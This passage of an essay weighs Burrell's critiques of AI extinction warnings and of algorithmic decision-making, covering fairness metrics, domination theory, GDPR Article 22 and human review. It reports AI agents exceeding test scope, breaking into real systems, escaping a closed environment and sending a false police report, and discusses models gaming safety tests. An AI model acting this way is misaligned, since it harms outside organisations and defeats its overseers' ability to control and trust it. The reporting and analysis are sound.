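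Burrell's claim therefore looks wrong about public opinion and unproven about governments and funders.

### Who gains from the warning?

Burrell gives Altman's warning as an example of a convenient one. Shortly before he signed the statement, Altman suggested that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave the continent. The proposed law covered matters such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI, which Burrell thought Altman would find harder to confront than a speculative future. He soon took back the threat to leave. But Perrigo reported in *Time* that June that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the same law while Altman was publicly asking for regulation.

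In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI developers. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) compares him to the railway tycoons, who found that laws they helped to write could protect them from newcomers. The comparison is plausible, because Altman could gain from licences that smaller rivals would struggle to get.

That reading fits most of the other signatories poorly. Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, replied to the critics in a *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They point out that most signatories, including themselves, were academics who did not work for industry.

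Brauner and Chan also argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. Developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes them to release it too early. One of their examples is the hospital program that predicted cost when it was supposed to identify need. The comparison is limited, because hospitals could correct that program by changing what it predicted, and the fear about advanced AI is that nobody would get the chance to correct it. Still, the independent audits that Brauner and Chan recommend could help with both present harms and extinction risk.

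Three years later the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against Anthropic, a leading AI company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the organisers also accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills and say that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

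Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about extinction, signed. So did Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL critique and, like Burrell, an affiliate of Data & Society. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The best-known organisers of the extinction warning attacked Anthropic when it was about to raise $81 billion, which they would hardly have done if the warning were only an industry tactic. But a company can exploit a warning it didn't invent, and the organisers' complaint is close to Burrell's. They think Anthropic profits from a reputation for guarding against a danger that it is helping to create.

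Some people have also given up something to make the warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. In any case, motive can't settle whether the danger is real, because people who benefit from giving a warning can still be right.

### Can anyone prove the warning wrong?

Burrell wrote that the threat "creates urgency, but is ultimately unfalsifiable", because nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet. The same is true of any forecast before its date, including one of sea levels in 2100. Scientists assess that forecast now by checking the steps it depends on, such as how fast the ice is melting.

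The argument about losing control of AI also depends on several steps. Capable systems would have to act outside their instructions and get access to things that matter. People would have to fail to notice or stop them, and the systems would have to become powerful enough to defeat human efforts to regain control. In 2023 even the early steps were largely speculative. Since then, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have provided some evidence for them.

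Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

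The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

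Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes other incidents. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations brought it against five AI developers in November. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to find out. It also cites news reports of an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A break-in at a health database is a privacy problem as well as a loss of control, so at least some of this danger now belongs on Burrell's list of present harms.

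These cases are evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, enter real systems and go unnoticed for days or months, but not that an AI has lasting aims of its own, would resist people who tried to shut it down, or could defeat them if it did. Those possibilities, like extinction, are still forecasts.

Outside experts have also begun to assess what companies say about the danger. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident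 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as they improve.

Recursive self-improvement is harder for the public to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to keep rivals from using it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

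Burrell's complaint is therefore partly justified as a criticism of the companies, though it is too strong as a criticism of the danger itself. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher on the other side of the debate, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra calls the science of losing control "nascent" and observes that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies can test whether models behave well, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass the tests. This weakens claims that models are safe at least as much as claims that they are dangerous, because a company can't prove its models safe with a test they may have learned to game.

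### Radiologists and robotaxis

Burrell also asks why anyone should trust forecasters with a bad record. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Burrell noted that by 2023 there was a major shortage of radiologists. In 2025, Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 of them, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

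Her other example is weaker in hindsight. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla didn't start a service until June 2025, when it launched a small one in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat. But by that spring Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, was already giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. Musk was wrong about the date and about which company would be first, but anyone who had concluded from his record that driverless taxis were a fantasy would also have been wrong.

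Bad forecasts are a better reason to distrust predicted dates than to dismiss the danger, since a possibility can deserve precautions even if nobody knows when it will arrive. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass people in skills such as planning and persuasion within 5 to 20 years, and his record with radiologists suggests treating that range with caution. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because they do much more than read scans and because hospitals are slow to change. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to a new product, but it helps less against an AI agent that gets into a hospital's computers without permission.

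### Power "in the machine"

Burrell's last objection is about responsibility. She compares the executives who signed the statement to the Wizard of Oz, who told his visitors to pay no attention to the man behind the curtain. She argues that if people believe the power lies in the machine, they will overlook the wealth and power its makers stand to gain.

The 2026 incidents show why she has a point. Saying that an AI "escaped" or "went rogue" leaves out whoever connected it to the internet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may overstate the independence of AI systems and so obscure human decisions about how to design and use them. But people can fear losing control of AI without overlooking those decisions. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs are suing the developers, and the *MisAnthropic* signatories object to Anthropic's power and its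 recklessness in the same sentence.

Vertesi and colleagues give the most developed recent version of Burrell's argument. One of them, danah boyd, founded Data & Society, and they thank Fourcade for her comments. They say that debates about AI are full of "decoys", which draw attention away from the investors and companies that are accumulating power. Well-meaning critics can create a decoy without meaning to. This avoids a weakness in Burrell's essay, because the argument doesn't depend on whether Altman was sincere.

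Vertesi and colleagues discuss existential risk under what they call the "safety decoy", in which leading AI companies present superintelligence as both inevitable and deadly, then offer themselves as the people best placed to make it safe. They object that this leaves the danger in the hands of those who will suffer least from AI's effects. That is a fair criticism of who makes the decisions, but it seems odd applied to extinction, which would kill everyone. Vertesi and colleagues don't try to estimate how likely extinction is, so their argument can't show that the worry is mistaken.

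They also go further than Burrell did. They call biased algorithms and suicides assisted by chatbots "reprehensible harms", but argue that even attention to these can serve the industry if it leaves the underlying concentration of power unchallenged. By that standard, much of the work Burrell wanted to protect from distraction could itself be a distraction. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the theory, since a company is taken to be protecting its power whether it resists regulation or asks for it.

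Their proposals include higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement. Either might be a good idea whether or not AI could cause extinction. But breaking up a large AI company would not, by itself, keep its agents inside a test environment.

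## What does she want instead of fairer algorithms?

Burrell's own proposals focus more directly on the person who receives a decision than taxes or antitrust law do. She made them in "Automated Decision-Making as Domination", her article in the 2024 *First Monday* issue, and explained them to Hendrix the following month.

Burrell had begun the paper years earlier and presented a version at a conference just before the pandemic. Many people were then discussing algorithmic fairness, the study of whether an automated system distributes benefits, burdens or errors justly between people or groups. Burrell thought this usually meant dividing a resource, such as money or opportunity, so that everyone got "a fair chunk of it". She was more alarmed that AI was "replacing human self-determination", and wanted to know when that is acceptable and what people give up when a system makes decisions without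 human input.

### Sixty loans for each group

If a lender's program approves 60 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, the approval rates are equal, so the lender satisfies a common fairness measure called demographic parity.

The program may still fail another measure of fairness. Suppose 75 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay a loan, and the program identifies all of them correctly. It approves 60 of the 75 in the first group, or 80%. In the second group it approves all 50, plus ten people who will default. A measure called equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, and the gap here is 20 percentage points.

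Fairness researchers could argue about which measure matters more and adjust the program, but that wouldn't answer Burrell's question. Suppose the lender later decides to favour people who have lived at the same address for five years. In each group, 15 people who would have got a loan no longer do, and 15 others get one instead, so the lender still approves 60 from each group. It doesn't have to announce the change or listen to anyone who objects, and nobody could detect it from the approval rates.

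Burrell told Hendrix that she is not a philosopher and wanted to bring in philosophers who had already criticised fairness as a measure of justice. Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that theories of justice paid too much attention to who gets what, and she counted limits on self-determination as an injustice in their own right. Kasirzadeh (2022) uses Young's work to argue that algorithmic fairness, as researchers currently practise it, leaves out injustices built into the structure of society, though Kasirzadeh wants to correct the field rather than abandon it.

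*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), another critique from within the field, calls the usual link between fairness measures and theories of just distribution too simplistic. Real systems make mistakes, so researchers should also ask who bears the burden when those systems depart from the ideal. Asking this would improve an audit of the lender, but the question is still about distribution, and asking it wouldn't give any applicant a say.

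### The kindly master

In republican political theory, which draws on ancient Rome, domination means being subject to someone's unchecked power, whether or not they use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has to keep him happy. He therefore rejects the definition of freedom as only the absence of interference, which would count the slave as free.

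Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination. Someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other person is in a position to make. The lender can change its criteria at will, and in this example nobody can hold it accountable for them.

It is less clear that refusing a loan counts as interference. A neighbour who declines to lend money doesn't dominate anyone. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, offers a way to distinguish a bank from the neighbour. People depend on medicine, finance, the courts and public administration for what they need to function as equals in society, and somebody who doesn't get medical care may be unable to find a job. This argument seems right for a hospital or a benefits office but is weaker for one bank among many, since a rejected applicant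 can try another with different criteria. That is little help, though, if all the banks buy their scores from the same agency.

Burrell's phrase "human self-determination" also conflates having a human make a decision with having control over decisions about one's own life. When a loan officer turns somebody down, a human has made the decision, but the applicant hasn't determined anything. Replacing an unaccountable program with a person could still leave nobody accountable for the decision.

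### Would a machine be a better master?

Two philosophers, Sparks and Jayaram, had already argued in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that anybody who cares about domination should want governments to automate more decisions. They start from the fact that officials have to interpret laws to apply them, which leaves citizens partly dependent on whichever official they happen to meet.

Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a police search on "reasonable suspicion". Voters may have had equal influence over that standard, and the person searched may be able to complain, but the standard is so vague that the officer still has wide freedom to choose whom to search. Pettit would accept this discretion if citizens can contest decisions and punish abuse, have good grounds to trust the official, and have equal influence over the law, and if the law rests on reasons they can all accept. Sparks and Jayaram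 reply that governments find it hard to earn that trust, and that even under these conditions the person searched is still subject to the officer's will.

Sparks and Jayaram conclude that replacing an official with a system like a traffic camera removes a source of domination. The camera has no will and applies the same rule to every driver, so people can learn the rule and plan around it. They don't have to flatter an official or worry about the official's mood.

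Officials can build their own preferences into the system, but Sparks and Jayaram answer that it is still an improvement if officials have to settle the criteria in advance, because they can't then single out a person they dislike. Sparks and Jayaram don't think this is enough, however. They give the example of a bank's loan program, which would "simply transmit the will of its creators" because customers don't choose the bankers, can't contest the decisions and may not accept the reasons for them. To pass their test, an automated system would need the backing of the people's representatives, consider only factors that everyone can accept, and allow appeals.

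They would therefore agree with Burrell about the lender in the example. A good reply to them needs to address who writes the rules and who can challenge those rules, but it doesn't need to show that humans decide better than machines. On both questions, a badly governed loan program fails in the same way as a badly governed loan officer.

Their argument also fits traffic cameras better than machine learning. Drivers can plan around a published speed limit, which nobody can do with thousands of fitted numbers, especially if the bank refits them every month. The opacity Burrell described in 2016 therefore removes much of the predictability that made automation attractive. A language model told to "approve reliable borrowers" has to interpret that vague instruction, which brings back something very like an official's discretion.

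Sparks and Jayaram admit to some unease of their own. A convicted person can resent a judge, who may feel that resentment, but it is pointless to blame a machine for a wrong decision, and its designers can say they never foresaw the case. The two philosophers suspect that being able to blame the people who judge us is part of living in a democratic community, though they aren't certain and note that a society differs from a marriage.

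### Participation with teeth

Maas cites Burrell's 2016 article on the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its output, but argues that solving this problem would not end domination. A dictator could explain when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, and they still couldn't make him act in their interests. Maas wants citizens to have "participation teeth", meaning legal powers that force developers and the organisations using AI to take citizens' views into account.

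Hamilton applies the same theory to advertising and social media. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise spoil the surprise. Hamilton says the man is dominated even though nobody has interfered with him. This stretches the idea rather far, because Pettit defines unjust interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen somebody's choices, and the advertiser isn't trying to ruin a proposal. Hamilton is more convincing when he argues that people can't simply leave social media, since those who delete their accounts still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. He wants users to have more control over recommendations, and he wants supranational institutions because a single country has trouble holding a multinational company to account.

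Burrell's remedies are more modest. Her article ends with a list of existing practices that organisations could use before, during and after designing a system. They include research with users, participation by affected groups, ways for people to send feedback straight into a system, and rules against automating certain decisions. She entered the technology industry through user-centred design, which is based on the idea that ordinary people understand their own needs better than engineers do.

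User research has a limit here, because the user of a lending program is the bank. A developer could interview dozens of loan officers, build exactly what they want and never meet an applicant. Involving the people affected would fill that gap, and kidney transplants in the United States provide at least one good example. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) presents a panel on David Robinson's book about how patients, doctors, data scientists and advocates worked together on a new way to match donated kidneys with recipients. An early proposal aimed to maximise the years of life that transplants would add, which would have favoured younger patients. Older patients objected, and the system that took effect in 2014 gave that aim much less weight.

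The process took about ten years. It also had some of the binding force that Maas asks for, since federal rules require public comment on how the transplant network allocates organs. By contrast, a bank can invite applicants to a workshop and ignore everything they say.

### A human fallback

Burrell told Hendrix that policymakers should look outside the United States, especially to Europe. She cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which she said requires a "human fallback", meaning that an organisation must be able to bring in a person to review an automated decision if someone objects to it.

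The provision she had in mind, Article 22, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 doesn't cover a program that only advises a human decision-maker.

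The European Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

In February 2025 the court decided the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Like the word weights in Burrell's spam filter, such an explanation would tell the customer what to change without showing that the refusal was justified.

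Article 22 may soon become weaker. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a wider package, described in White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. The customer could still ask for human review afterwards. National governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the amendments were not yet law. Britain has already loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most fully automated decisions if the organisation offers safeguards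 such as human review.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

A right to human review protects people much less if the reviewer just agrees with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to about 46%. These radiologists were specialists looking at the evidence itself, which many reviewers of credit decisions will not do.

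Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a program that scores the risk. A technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice that a score didn't fit the case.

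In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that promising oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. Doctors also did little to correct the American hospital program.

So reviewers can catch some errors, but a law can't assume that they will. They seem to do better when they have information of their own and permission to disagree. A reviewer who works for the lender will also normally apply the lender's criteria, so if the loan applicant complains about the five-year address rule, the reviewer may confirm that the program applied it correctly and close the case. To contest the rule itself, the applicant needs a court, a regulator or some other body that the lender doesn't control.

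### Which decisions should stay human?

Burrell would also forbid automating some decisions. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) makes the milder proposal that organisations should not leave decisions about credit, health care, employment or criminal justice entirely to automated systems. A program could still do most of the work under human oversight. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a few uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and the use of a person's profile or personality traits alone to predict that they will commit a crime.

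Sparks and Jayaram's argument applies to every such ban, because a decision taken away from a machine goes back to an official. A ban on automated prison sentences is easy to defend, since the stakes are enormous and a prisoner should have a judge to hold responsible. A ban on automated parking fines would be harder to defend, because an official might use their discretion to excuse a friend of the mayor.

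Burrell doesn't want technologists to settle these questions. She told Hendrix that policymakers see a complicated technology and defer to the people who build it, who can then say, in effect, "You have to trust me". Burrell, who has a computer science degree, called this "very dangerous" and said that if only technologists can regulate a technology, perhaps society shouldn't use it in so many domains. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly supports her, because the judges didn't need to understand the credit agency's formula to decide that its customer deserved an explanation. But someone with technical skill still has to check whether the explanation matches what the program does.

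### Narrow tools after general-purpose agents

Burrell's alternative is AI built for a single problem in a single domain, an idea she took from Gebru and Torres. She calls this traditional engineering.

Such a program is easier to test, because its developers can say in advance what a correct answer looks like. It may not be easier to understand, since her digit reader and spam filter each had one job and were still opaque. A program with one job can also be given the wrong one, as the hospital program was.

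Narrow tools are still a realistic choice where a regulator requires them. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology and each for a stated purpose. An ordinary office now has more incentive to use a general-purpose model. A company that already pays for one can have it screen job applications by writing a page of instructions, without collecting examples or training anything. The result looks like a narrow tool to the applicant, but the model keeps all its other abilities, and its developer may never have tested it for this use.

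Burrell's idea probably has to change to fit general-purpose systems. A bank could restrict a general-purpose agent to reading loan files, with no internet access and no authority to refuse anybody a loan, but the agent would still have abilities that a program built only for lending would lack. If a restriction failed, the agent could use them. One such restriction did fail when a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the open internet during security tests.
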